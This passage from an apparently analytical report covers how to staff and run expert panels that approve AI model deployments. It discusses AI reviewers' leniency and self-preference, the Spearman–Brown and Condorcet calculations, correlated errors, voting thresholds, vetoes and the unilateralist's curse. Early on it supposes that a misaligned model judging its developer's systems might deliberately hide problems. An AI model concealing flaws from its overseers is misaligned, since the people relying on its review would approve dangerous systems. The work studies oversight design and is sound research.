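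The effect is therefore small on average and depends on the instructions, but it could still change the decision in a borderline case. It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI, since clearer writing may sway human reviewers too, and neither team asked people to review the rewritten papers. But a developer can test as many drafts as it likes on a publicly available model and submit the one that scores best, which it can't do with a human evaluator.

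### Models that judge their own work

Developers already use their own models to help check their systems. A model used this way may favour work like its own, overlook the same problems as the model it is judging, or, if it is misaligned, deliberately hide problems.

The research group Epoch AI found signs of the first problem in recent models. It gave six of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, tasks from its staff's ordinary work. That work includes graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, yet they preferred their own output to better human work. The cause may be poor judgement rather than favouritism, since a model that can't tell what would improve its own report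 may also fail to see why another report is better.

Zubeldia and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide which planted errors each review had found, and none of the three favored reviews by its own developer's models. The likely reason is that whether a review mentions a particular error is nearly a factual question, which leaves less room for taste than judging which of two reports is better. One of the researchers checked 132 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 127. In the other five, the AI judges had credited a review with an error that it had not found.

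AI judges can be lenient even when they aren't judging themselves. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their study, an AI judge rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, important and well supported. The scientists had given that rating to 60%.

Using another developer's model reduces the risk of favouritism and deliberate concealment, but it may do little about shared blind spots. In Hossain's study, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different developers and at 0.40 between three Gemini models. To find out what its AI reviewer overlooks, a panel should test it on safety cases with planted flaws, whoever made the model.

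### Checking claims, widening the list and voting

The evidence best supports using AI reviewers to check stated claims. They can recalculate figures, compare a report's summary with its results, and read code that human reviewers rarely open. One scientist in Kim's study was impressed that GPT-5.2 had examined a paper's code, which the scientist seldom had time to do. People can usually verify such findings quickly, so a false alarm wastes little time. But the panel could mistakenly treat a review that reports no errors as approval, and even Skepthical missed 29% of the planted errors in astrophysics.

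AI reviewers can also add concerns to the panel's list. As with a checklist, the evaluators should write down their own doubts before they read the AI report. The first AI reviewer adds the most. A second is more likely to help if it uses different tools or methods, rather than just a model from another company. Someone still has to decide which concerns matter, since AI reviewers often misjudge how serious a problem is.

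Letting an AI reviewer vote is harder to justify, because the score behind the vote may change with the prompt and the developer can practise against the model beforehand. The best argument for it is that human votes are noisy too. Replacing one of several people with an AI reviewer would also reduce a panel's diversity only a little. Kim and colleagues found that an AI reviewer's criticisms overlapped with a human's only slightly more than another human's did (5% of pairs against 3%).

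The case weakens further when several AI reviewers vote. On a panel of three people and four AI reviewers, the AI reviewers could share a blind spot and outvote three people who had all noticed the flaw. Some funders already give AI a smaller part in decisions. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses it to pick out weak grant applications, but rejects one without full review only if two human experts also judge it weak. A deployment panel would need the reverse safeguard, because wrongly approving a system is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. An AI reviewer could send a doubtful safety case for closer examination, but people should still review every case it approves.

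## How many evaluators a decision needs

People still have to review every safety case, and the number of evaluators a developer should appoint depends on whether the panel averages its members' ratings, votes or searches for hazards. Five evaluators may be enough for a vote but far too few to find most of the hazards. In all three tasks, extra evaluators help much less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

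### Averaging ratings

Suppose the members of a panel each rate a model's risk and the panel takes the average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of that average:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Here k is the number of evaluators and R is the intraclass correlation (ICC) of one evaluator's rating, which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between models. The evaluators account for the other 1 − R. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the variance from real differences at R and shrinks the variance from evaluators to (1 − R)/k. The ICC of the average is therefore R / (R + (1 − R)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

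Rearranging it gives the number of evaluators needed to reach a target:

k = R_k(1 − R) / (R(1 − R_k))

If one rating has a reliability of 0.2 and the panel wants its combined rating to reach 0.8, it needs (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16 evaluators.

| Reliability of one rating | Average of three | Evaluators needed for 0.8 | Evaluators needed for 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.16 (psychiatrists rating likelihood of harm) | 0.36 | 21 | 48 |
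| 0.20 | 0.43 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.34 (NIH applications of all qualities) | 0.61 | 8 | 18 |

A reliability of about 0.3 is realistic for a single conference review. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) fitted a simulation to the NeurIPS experiments and estimated that the noise in one review has 2.45 times the variance of the papers' quality, which gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 2.45), or 0.29.

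A panel doesn't need a reliability of 0.8 for every model, because some models are far from the approval threshold. If evaluators' errors have a standard deviation of one point, a single evaluator is usually enough for a model two points from the threshold. For a model half a point away, the panel needs 11 independent evaluators to bring the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%.

### Why published recommendations differ so much

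Researchers who study grant review have reached answers ranging from five reviewers to tens of thousands. The largest comes from Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*. At the time, NIH scored applications from 1 to 5 and calculated the averages to two decimal places. Kaplan and colleagues worked out how many reviewers would make an average that precise, using the standard formula for the size of a survey:

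n = (1.96 × σ / L)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of reviewers' scores for the same application, and L is the margin of error at 95% confidence. The paper had no suitable data from NIH, so it set σ to 1, based on undergraduates' ratings of ten proposals for short films. With that value, a margin of one point takes 4 reviewers, a margin of 0.1 takes 384 and a margin of 0.01 takes 38,416.

The last figure is a good reason for NIH to ignore hundredths of a point, but it isn't a realistic target for any panel. The first figure is too low for choosing between two applications, because both averages contain errors. With the same σ, each application needs about eight reviewers before a one-point gap between their averages is statistically significant.

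In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analyzed scores from an experiment originally designed to study bias. In it, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, so each application had about 26 reviewers. The average overall score from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it took 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one score had a reliability of about 0.08, and reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers.

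Range restriction probably raised these numbers, as it did in Pier's study. NIH eventually funded all 48 projects, although half of the applications were earlier versions it had rejected. Reviewers agreed more about the applicants than about the research, possibly because they could count past grants and publications. Forscher and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can be reliable without being valid.

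Snell (2015), in *Menage a Quoi?*, recommends five reviewers. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research had nine reviewers independently score each of 100 fellowship applications. Snell simulated panels of 1 to 21 members by drawing at random from each application's nine scores, and checked how often adding a reviewer changed which applications won funding. The gains in consistency levelled off at about five reviewers.

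But this test makes small panels look more reliable than they are. Each larger panel kept the smaller panel's scores and added one, so a panel of five and a panel of six had five scores in common. Even if every score were random, the two panels' averages would correlate at √(5/6), or 0.91. The result shows that adding a sixth reviewer rarely changes the decision, but it doesn't show that five different reviewers would make the same decision.

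The three recommendations differ because they have different aims. Kaplan's team wanted a precise score, Forscher's wanted scores that mostly reflect the applications, and Snell looked for the point where another reviewer is no longer worth the cost. A panel whose mistakes could kill people would need more reviewers to reach that point. Funders often can't recruit even the lowest of these numbers. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a synthesis of research on funders' methods, suggests at least three reviewers as a realistic compromise, because small funders may struggle to find two.

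### Majority votes

Voting seems to need fewer people. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered judges who choose between two options, are equally accurate, are each right more than half the time and make independent errors. He proved that a larger odd-numbered group of such judges is more likely to reach the correct decision by majority vote, and that this probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

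If each of five judges is right 70% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

Nine such judges would be right 90% of the time and eleven 92%.

The requirement that judges be right more than half the time has to hold separately for safe and dangerous models. Suppose 90% of models are safe enough, and each evaluator correctly approves 97% of these but refuses only 40% of the dangerous ones. One evaluator gives the correct verdict 91% of the time, and a majority of five raises this to 93%. But the majority approves 68% of the dangerous models, compared with 60% for one evaluator. A developer that tests its panel should therefore measure the two kinds of error separately. It can also let fewer than three refusals block a model.

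Independence is even harder to achieve. Secret ballots stop members from copying each other, but their votes will still be correlated if they have read the same evidence or learned the same methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Considering only cases with the same evidence might restore independence, but when that evidence is misleading, most members may be wrong, and a majority vote then makes an error more likely.

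A more realistic version of the theorem allows for misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better if evidence helps judges more often than it misleads them, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100%. If a developer's tests would mislead most evaluators on one model in twenty, even a panel of a thousand would usually get that model wrong. A new test by an outside organisation could improve the panel's decisions more than adding any number of evaluators.

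Extra members can also make a panel worse if they are less accurate than the existing ones. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* (Libby and Glass, 2010) starts with three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time, so their majority is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two judges who are right only 60% of the time lowers this to 86.9%. It takes 22 of these weaker judges for the larger panel to outperform the original three. Adding judges who are right 70% of the time helps from the start. This matters for AI safety because a developer will probably appoint the best available experts first, so those it adds later are likely to be less accurate.

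### Noticing a hazard

When a panel searches for hazards, one person who notices a problem can be enough. If each of k evaluators independently has a chance p of noticing a particular hazard, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that somebody notices is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The number of evaluators needed depends heavily on p:

| Chance that one evaluator notices | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
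|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6.4% (one NeurIPS reviewer's share of all estimated issues) | 35 | 46 | 70 |
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 29% (a major error planted in the first BMJ paper) | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 40% | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The top row is too pessimistic for serious hazards, since it counts every minor issue that a reviewer might raise. But the formula is too optimistic in treating all hazards as equally easy to notice. Suppose each evaluator has a 35% chance of noticing each hazard in one half of the set and a 5% chance for each hazard in the other half. The average is still 20%, but eleven evaluators would find only 71% of the hazards, not 91%, and finding 90% would take 32 evaluators.

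The NeurIPS reviews fit this pattern. With nearly eight reviewers per paper, each with a 6.4% chance of raising a given issue, the formula predicts that together they would raise about 40% of the issues. Liu and colleagues estimated that they raised 31%. The estimated total number of issues is uncertain, but the shortfall suggests that reviewers kept noticing the same easy problems.

A larger panel will also report more hazards that aren't real. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of raising a serious but mistaken objection, a panel of eleven has a 43% chance of having to investigate at least one.

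### When evaluators make the same mistakes

If several evaluators have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the panel has an effective number of judges of:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average rating of k evaluators with correlated errors is as precise as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent evaluators, where ρ is the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. If each evaluator's error has variance σ², the average of k ratings has an error variance of σ²/k when the errors are independent. When they are correlated, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, because the evaluators share part of their error and averaging can't remove that part. Dividing σ² by this second variance gives the equivalent number of independent evaluators.

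| Panel members | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, and no panel, however large, can exceed 1/0.3 = 3.3. Using this formula, Kohli calculated that nine AI models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges on one set of language questions. Panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six on three sets of this kind. The human estimate is rough because it comes from randomly drawn labels, and the annotators were not experts on a safety panel.

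Reducing the correlation between evaluators can help more than enlarging the panel. At the correlation Kohli measured (0.39), a panel of models would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges, however many models it included. Halving the correlation would make nine models equivalent to about 3.5.

The correlation ρ is easy to confuse with R in the Spearman–Brown formula. R measures how far evaluators' ratings agree for any reason, including shared errors, whereas ρ measures only how far their errors agree. High reliability can therefore make a large panel look more accurate than it is. A developer can calculate R from the ratings alone but needs cases with known answers to estimate ρ.

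For example, suppose the variance in true risk between models is 1, the variance of the error that evaluators share is 0.5, and the variance of each evaluator's own error is 3.5. One rating has a reliability of 1.5/5 = 0.3, so the average of 21 evaluators' ratings has a reliability of 0.9. But only 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 3.5/21) = 60% of the variance in that average comes from true risk, and adding more evaluators could never raise this share above 67%. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their simulation, which counts any taste that all reviewers share as quality.

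Shared blind spots limit how far adding evaluators can reduce false approvals. Suppose everyone the developer might appoint would miss one serious hazard in ten, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of noticing each of the others. Eleven evaluators would together notice 82% of hazards, and even a thousand would notice only 90%. If each dangerous model has one serious hazard and the panel has no other reason to refuse it, the panel will approve at least 10% of dangerous models, whatever its size. The two hospital teams that failed to list omitted doses shared a blind spot of this kind, and a third team with the same habits might have had it too.

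### Better evaluators, more time and different specialisms

A few good evaluators can replace many average ones, because a panel's chance of noticing a hazard depends strongly on p, each evaluator's chance of noticing it. If p is 20%, a panel needs eleven people for a 90% chance that at least one notices the hazard, and if p is 40%, it needs five. Doubling p may be realistic, since reviewers whom journal editors rated highly found twice as many planted flaws as those rated poorly.

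More time may help in the same way, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. If evaluators find hazards at a constant rate as they read, doubling their time has the same effect as doubling their number. This can't continue indefinitely, because a person who doesn't know about a type of attack won't notice it by rereading. Extra time probably helps most with long documents that evaluators would otherwise skim, while adding a person with a different background is more useful for hazards that the current members wouldn't recognise.

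Suppose a safety case has equal numbers of problems in three fields, such as biology, computer security and the behaviour of AI models, and that each specialist notices 50% of the problems in their own field and 10% of the others. Nine specialists in the same field would find 99.8% of the problems in that field but only 61% of the rest, or 74% overall. A panel with three specialists from each field would find 93% of all the problems.

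Barrett and colleagues recommend a mixed team for reviewing AI safety cases, with experience in areas such as safety engineering in other industries, AI risk assessment and testing AI models.

The 93% figure applies to a panel in which everyone reads the whole case. Specialists who read only their own sections can study them more closely, but they may miss problems that involve more than one section. For instance, the security specialists might accept a weak monitor because they assume the model can't do much harm, while the biologists accept the model's dangerous knowledge because they assume the monitor will catch misuse. A panel that divides the work should therefore have at least two people read each section and somebody read the whole case.

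### Weighting evaluators by tested accuracy

A panel can also give more weight to members who have proved more accurate. The best-studied way to do this is the Classical Model, also called Cooke's method after the mathematician Roger Cooke. Risk analysts have used it for volcanoes, ice sheets and nuclear safety, where they need probabilities and have little data.

Alongside the questions that the analyst wants answered, the experts get some whose answers are already known to the analyst or will become known later. For every question, each expert gives three numbers. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The analyst then scores each expert on two things:

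- **Statistical accuracy.** The true values should fall below an expert's lowest number 5% of the time, in each of the two middle ranges 45% of the time, and above the highest number 5% of the time. The score is the probability that an expert who really was this accurate would deviate from those shares at least as much as this expert did.
- **Informativeness.** Experts score higher for narrower ranges, so nobody can do well just by giving enormous ones.

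The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

The weights can differ greatly. Suppose two equally informative experts each answer ten test questions. The true value falls below the first expert's lowest number on one question and above the highest on another. For the second expert, it falls below the lowest number on three questions and above the highest on three others. Their accuracy scores are 0.83 and 0.0018, so the first expert gets about 460 times as much weight.

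Such large differences may be justified, because many experts do badly on these questions. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke cover in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated the weights from 80% of each study's test questions, then compared the weighted panel with an equally weighted one on the other 20%. The weighted panel scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that weighting scored better in 42 of 49 studies, with 530 experts in all.

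In those 49 studies, the weighted panels were slightly less statistically accurate on new questions than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but they scored better overall because their ranges were narrower. Narrower ranges are useful if they still contain the true value as often as claimed, but a deployment panel might prefer a wider range to a slightly overconfident one.

Most of the improvement in single best estimates came from asking experts for ranges, not from the weights. The usual approach, averaging the experts' middle estimates, gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted method's. Combining their full ranges with equal weights cut this to about 1.13 times. A deployment panel could get much of the benefit by asking evaluators for ranges and weighting them equally, without finding test questions.

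Critics have long doubted whether the advantage is real. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons judged the method by its own scoring formula, using the same questions that had set the weights. Later studies used separate questions but kept the formula. The statistician Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and found that weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found no significant advantage across 40 studies, though their earlier analysis of 28 had found one.

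Cooke replies that Clemen's test, which removes one question at a time, is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads half the time. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their combined estimate is correctly 50%. But if the analyst removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert seems more accurate and the combined estimate rises to 68% heads. The analyst then tests that estimate on the removed toss. Cooke's objection is sound, but much of the evidence for weighting comes from him and his co-workers.

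A short test also gives an uncertain measure of an expert's skill. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that weighting experts equally avoids this uncertainty. The test questions may also be related, so one surprising event makes an expert look wrong on several of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in three social science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

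Luck doesn't explain all the differences in experts' performance, however. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel. If no expert had lasting skill, this would have had little effect on how much performance varied within a panel, but it varied far more in the real panels than in the scrambled ones.

Cooke's method could help a deployment panel estimate quantities that somebody can later measure. For example, before the results of a new test come out, evaluators could predict how many hours attackers will need to jailbreak the model. Accurate predictions would be some evidence of good judgment about AI systems, though not necessarily about disasters that have never happened.

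The method is unsuitable for finding hazards because it can reduce a panel to one person. In 12 of the 33 studies, its best-performing version gave the same result as the best expert alone. That may produce a good estimate, but it would ignore an evaluator who predicts poorly and is the only one to notice a flaw. A panel can weight its members' estimates and still treat everyone's objections equally.

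### The cost in experts and time

Libby and Glass calculate the best panel size by adding the cost of a panel's judges to the expected cost of its mistakes. When a mistake costs 55 times as much as a judge, the cheapest majority-vote panel has seven judges if each is right 70% of the time, but only five if each is right 65% of the time. More accurate judges can justify a larger panel because each extra pair prevents more mistakes than a less accurate pair would.

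A mistake about a powerful AI model could cost so much that experts' fees hardly matter. Each reviewer of DeepMind's safety case spent about two-thirds of a month on it. At an assumed $20,000 a month, two more evaluators would cost about $27,000. Suppose one model in ten is too dangerous, and approving such a model creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. If each evaluator is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, going from nine evaluators to eleven would save an average of about $200,000 per decision, even ignoring deaths. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the two extra evaluators would add the equivalent of only about a tenth of an independent evaluator.

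A shortage of experts is the more serious limit. At the rate of the DeepMind review, 11 evaluators would spend about seven person-months on each case, and 35 would spend about 23. Few people have the necessary skills, and some of them work for the developer or its competitors. A larger panel needn't take much longer to study a case, since evaluators can read in parallel, but recruiting its members and resolving their objections will take more time. If the model is safe enough to deploy, that delay amounts to a false refusal while it lasts.

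A panel can save effort by starting with a few evaluators and adding more only where they could change the decision. Snell suggests something similar for grants. In a competition that funds a quarter of applications, five reviewers could reject about 45% and accept about 5% without further review, leaving the remaining effort for the other half.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this approach for NeurIPS, where they estimate that reviewers spent 184,000 hours on the 2026 submissions. Increasing the number of full reviews per paper from three to eight would raise a strong paper's chance of acceptance (one ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%) from 74% to 90%, but would take almost three times as many reviewer hours. In an alternative design, an AI system first rejects papers that aren't ready, people then rank short summaries, and only the finalists get full reviews. In the simulation,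 this design raised the chance to 95.5% with little more than half of today's hours. The result depends on the untested assumption that judging a summary within a ranking is no noisier than a full review.

A deployment panel can't copy this design directly, because a summary may leave out the hazard. It could instead have about five evaluators from different fields read the whole case, then bring in more specialists for the claims that approval depends on. If the specialists keep raising serious new concerns, the panel is still too small, even if its original members all agree.

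## How disagreement should change the decision

Even a panel of the right size will sometimes split, so it needs a rule for turning a split vote into a decision. Whether a majority vote is the best rule depends on how often members make each kind of error and how bad each kind would be.

### How many objections should block a model

Suppose five evaluators judge independently. Each flags an unsafe model with a probability of 0.7 and a safe one with a probability of 0.2. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real deployment panel. Under majority rule, an unsafe model gets through if at most two evaluators flag it, and the chance of that is:

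0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ = 0.163

The panel could instead block on two flags, or on one. The table compares these rules over 1,000 models, 50 of them unsafe. The last three columns give the total cost of the panel's mistakes if a false approval costs 20, 100 or 500 times as much as a false refusal, counting one false refusal as 1:

| Flags needed to block | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked | Cost at 20 times | Cost at 100 times | Cost at 500 times |
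|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 16.3% | 5.8% | 218 | 870 | 4,132 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 26.3% | 280 | 403 | 1,019 |
| 1 | 0.24% | 67.2% | 641 | 651 | 699 |

The number of flags a panel should require to block a model depends on the ratio of the expected cost of approving an unsafe model to the expected cost of blocking a safe one. The best rule is three flags at a ratio of 20, two at 100 and one at 500. If an unsafe model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, approving it costs $100 million on average. The ratio is then 20 if blocking a safe model costs $5 million, and 100 if it costs $1 million. The panel should therefore require fewer flags when a refusal costs less, for instance because it lasts only two weeks.

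We can also work out what a split vote implies about a particular model. If f evaluators flag it, the odds that it is unsafe are:

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.7 / 0.2)ᶠ × (0.3 / 0.8)⁵⁻ᶠ

Each additional flag in place of an approval multiplies the odds by about 9. Blocking is the cheaper choice when these odds are greater than 1 divided by the cost ratio:

| Flags | Chance that the model is unsafe | Blocking is cheaper if the cost ratio is above |
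|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2,562 |
| 1 | 0.36% | 275 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 29 |
| 3 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.04 |

If two of the five evaluators flag the model, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 5% to 3.3%, but at a ratio of 100 the panel should still block it. If the ratio is above 2,562, the panel should block even a model that nobody flags. A stricter voting rule would not help in that case, because even a unanimous vote from five evaluators of this accuracy is too weak to justify approval, so the developer needs better evidence.

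The best rule also depends on how common unsafe models are. If only 1% of models were unsafe, blocking on three flags would be the best rule at a ratio of 100. The figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the evaluators share a blind spot, so they flag a tenth of unsafe models no more often than safe models, but still flag 70% of unsafe models on average. Blocking on a single flag would then approve 3.4% of unsafe models instead of 0.24%.

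### When members vote against their own evidence

The analysis so far assumes that each evaluator votes honestly. In 1998 the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that requiring unanimity can give people a reason not to. If a jury needs every vote to convict, one juror's vote changes the verdict only when all the others vote to convict. In that case the defendant is probably guilty, so a juror with doubts may vote to convict anyway.

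A rule that lets any one evaluator block a model has the same structure. An evaluator's flag changes the decision only if the other four approve. If they do, the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.36%, even counting this evaluator's own doubts. If approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, blocking is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 1%, so an evaluator who wants the best decision should approve the model despite those doubts.

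If everyone always reasoned this way, nobody would flag anything, and the other members' approvals would no longer be reassuring. In equilibrium, where no member can improve the decision by changing only their own behaviour, an evaluator with doubts flags the model 86% of the time. Under the veto rule, the panel then approves 1.0% of unsafe models instead of 0.24%, and it still blocks 61% of safe ones.

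Adding members makes this worse. With 20 strategic evaluators, any of whom can block, the panel approves 1.5% of unsafe models and blocks 67% of safe ones. If blocking instead required flags from nine of the 20 members, the panel would approve 0.5% of unsafe models and block 1.0% of safe ones, and members would have no reason to hide their doubts.

Real people behave somewhat like this. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, people in groups of three or six each received a private clue about the right answer. Under a unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of a conviction even though their own clue suggested innocence. Contrary to the theory, groups still made fewer wrongful "convictions" under unanimity than under majority rule.

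The theory also leaves out mistrials and communication between jurors. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) added both to the model and found that jurors could then have good reason to vote honestly. A deployment panel usually has equivalents of both, since members can ask for more tests instead of deciding and can talk to each other. But requiring unanimity may not make them talk more. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that it doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

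For a deployment panel, the problem arises mainly when the rule is stricter than its members think is justified. The same evaluator would flag the model honestly if they considered approving a dangerous model 500 times as bad as blocking a safe one, because blocking would then be worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeded 0.2%. A developer that wants a one-flag rule should therefore first make sure that its evaluators accept the weighting of the two errors behind it.

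### When one approval is enough, and when every approval is necessary

A model may face several panels as well as several evaluators. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares three ways of choosing projects. In a committee, everyone evaluates each project, and it goes ahead if enough members approve. In a hierarchy, a project has to pass each level in turn. In a "polyarchy", it goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves.

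They show that a committee should require at least a majority for approval if an average project would lose money without screening and members approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones. In the voting example, the first condition holds at any cost ratio above 19, because there are 19 safe models for every unsafe one. The second holds because evaluators approve 30% of unsafe models and reject 20% of safe ones. Consistent with this result, the best rule requires three approvals out of five at a ratio of 20, four at 100 and five at 500.

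Sah and Stiglitz also found that the number of approvals required should grow more slowly than the committee. At a ratio of 100, our panel should require four approvals out of five, but only 12 out of 20. Requiring every member to approve becomes harder to justify as a panel grows.

OpenAI's separate reviews for internal use and public release resemble a hierarchy. If a different, independent panel did each review under a two-flag rule, about 0.1% of unsafe models would pass both, but 46% of safe ones would fail at least one. In practice, the second review would probably catch fewer unsafe models than these figures imply, because the same advisory group can check both decisions and may repeat its mistakes.

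A hierarchy also saves work because it can stop at the first rejection. If our five evaluators read a safety case in turn and stopped at the first flag, they would need an average of 3.3 readings instead of five. But nobody would learn whether the remaining evaluators shared the objection, so the developer could not measure how well the evaluators agree.

Resubmission turns even a strict panel into a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. A two-flag panel approves an unsafe model 3.1% of the time. If the developer can take the same model to five such panels in turn, the chance that at least one approves it rises to 14.5%. The same problem arises when a developer can choose among several certified verifiers. Panels should therefore reconsider a refused model only if the developer brings new evidence or has made a real change, and they should take the earlier flags into account.

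If five developers each build a similar unsafe model, there is also a 14.5% chance that at least one of their panels approves one. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic person decides whether it happens. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm.

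In their model, well-meaning actors each estimate an action's true value and go ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, bell-shaped error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, at least one of five does so 58% of the time, and at least one of 20 does so 97% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence, holding a majority vote, or having each actor demand a larger margin of benefit. A fixed rule that gives the decision to one arbitrary person also removes the bias towards action, but leaves all of that person's errors. OpenAI's arrangement, in which the chief executive decides, therefore avoids the unilateralist's curse within the company, but does not address other companies that might release a similar model.

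Competition may make the problem worse than their model implies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI developers who each want to be first. If a developer trusts itself more than its rival, expecting a worse disaster gives it a stronger reason to release early, because it fears what the rival would do. Stricter internal panels can't fully solve this, since each developer may worry that its caution only helps a less careful rival.

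Critics reply that acting without permission has often been good for the world. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. But people may remember bold successes better than bold failures, and a good record for whistleblowers is weak evidence for releasing a model that could cause irreversible harm.

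### Should one member have a veto?

The curse also works in reverse, because when any member can block an action, the most pessimistic one decides. This is why our one-flag rule blocks 67% of safe models. Three arguments for a veto still deserve attention.

First, members may be responsible for different risks. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes release decisions in which every team has to find a system acceptable. Suppose only one of five evaluators specialises in an unsafe model's hazard. The specialist flags the model 70% of the time, but the other four flag it only 20% of the time, the same rate at which they flag safe models. The two-flag rule then approves 53% of such models, and the one-flag rule approves 12%.

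The second argument is about consent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses computer chips that would enforce international rules on AI development. If new rules needed every state's approval, any one state could halt the whole industry. The paper suggests that this might be desirable, because the risks of advanced AI affect everyone. It also considers requiring approval from only some states, and letting those that disagree fall back on older, more restrictive rules.

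Third, a panel that can only advise may change nothing. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues for vetoes over military uses of AI research, with narrow triggers set in advance, collective decisions, appeals and protection from retaliation. With a similar aim, the Future of Life Institute proposes ending the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the company's safety group. However, the paper's mathematical model assumes that a veto is fully effective, so it can't show that one would be.

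A veto also means that someone who wants to stop a release, such as a competitor, needs to influence only one panel member. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this risk of capture. A developer that appoints its own panel may be able to secure approval just as easily, by not reappointing anyone who uses the veto.

Members may also be afraid to block a valuable product alone. If that fear lowered each evaluator's chance of flagging an unsafe model from 70% to 40%, the one-flag rule would approve 7.8% of unsafe models, more than twice as many as honest members would approve under the two-flag rule. Other members may fear blame for a disaster more than for a delay, and flag too many models. If they flagged 30% of safe models instead of 20%, the one-flag rule would block 83% of safe models.

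Finally, members can use a veto to win concessions on something else. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have used theirs to serve national interests as well as what they considered the common good. Frequent vetoes and long delays would also give a developer a reason to avoid the panel, for instance by presenting a new model as a minor update.

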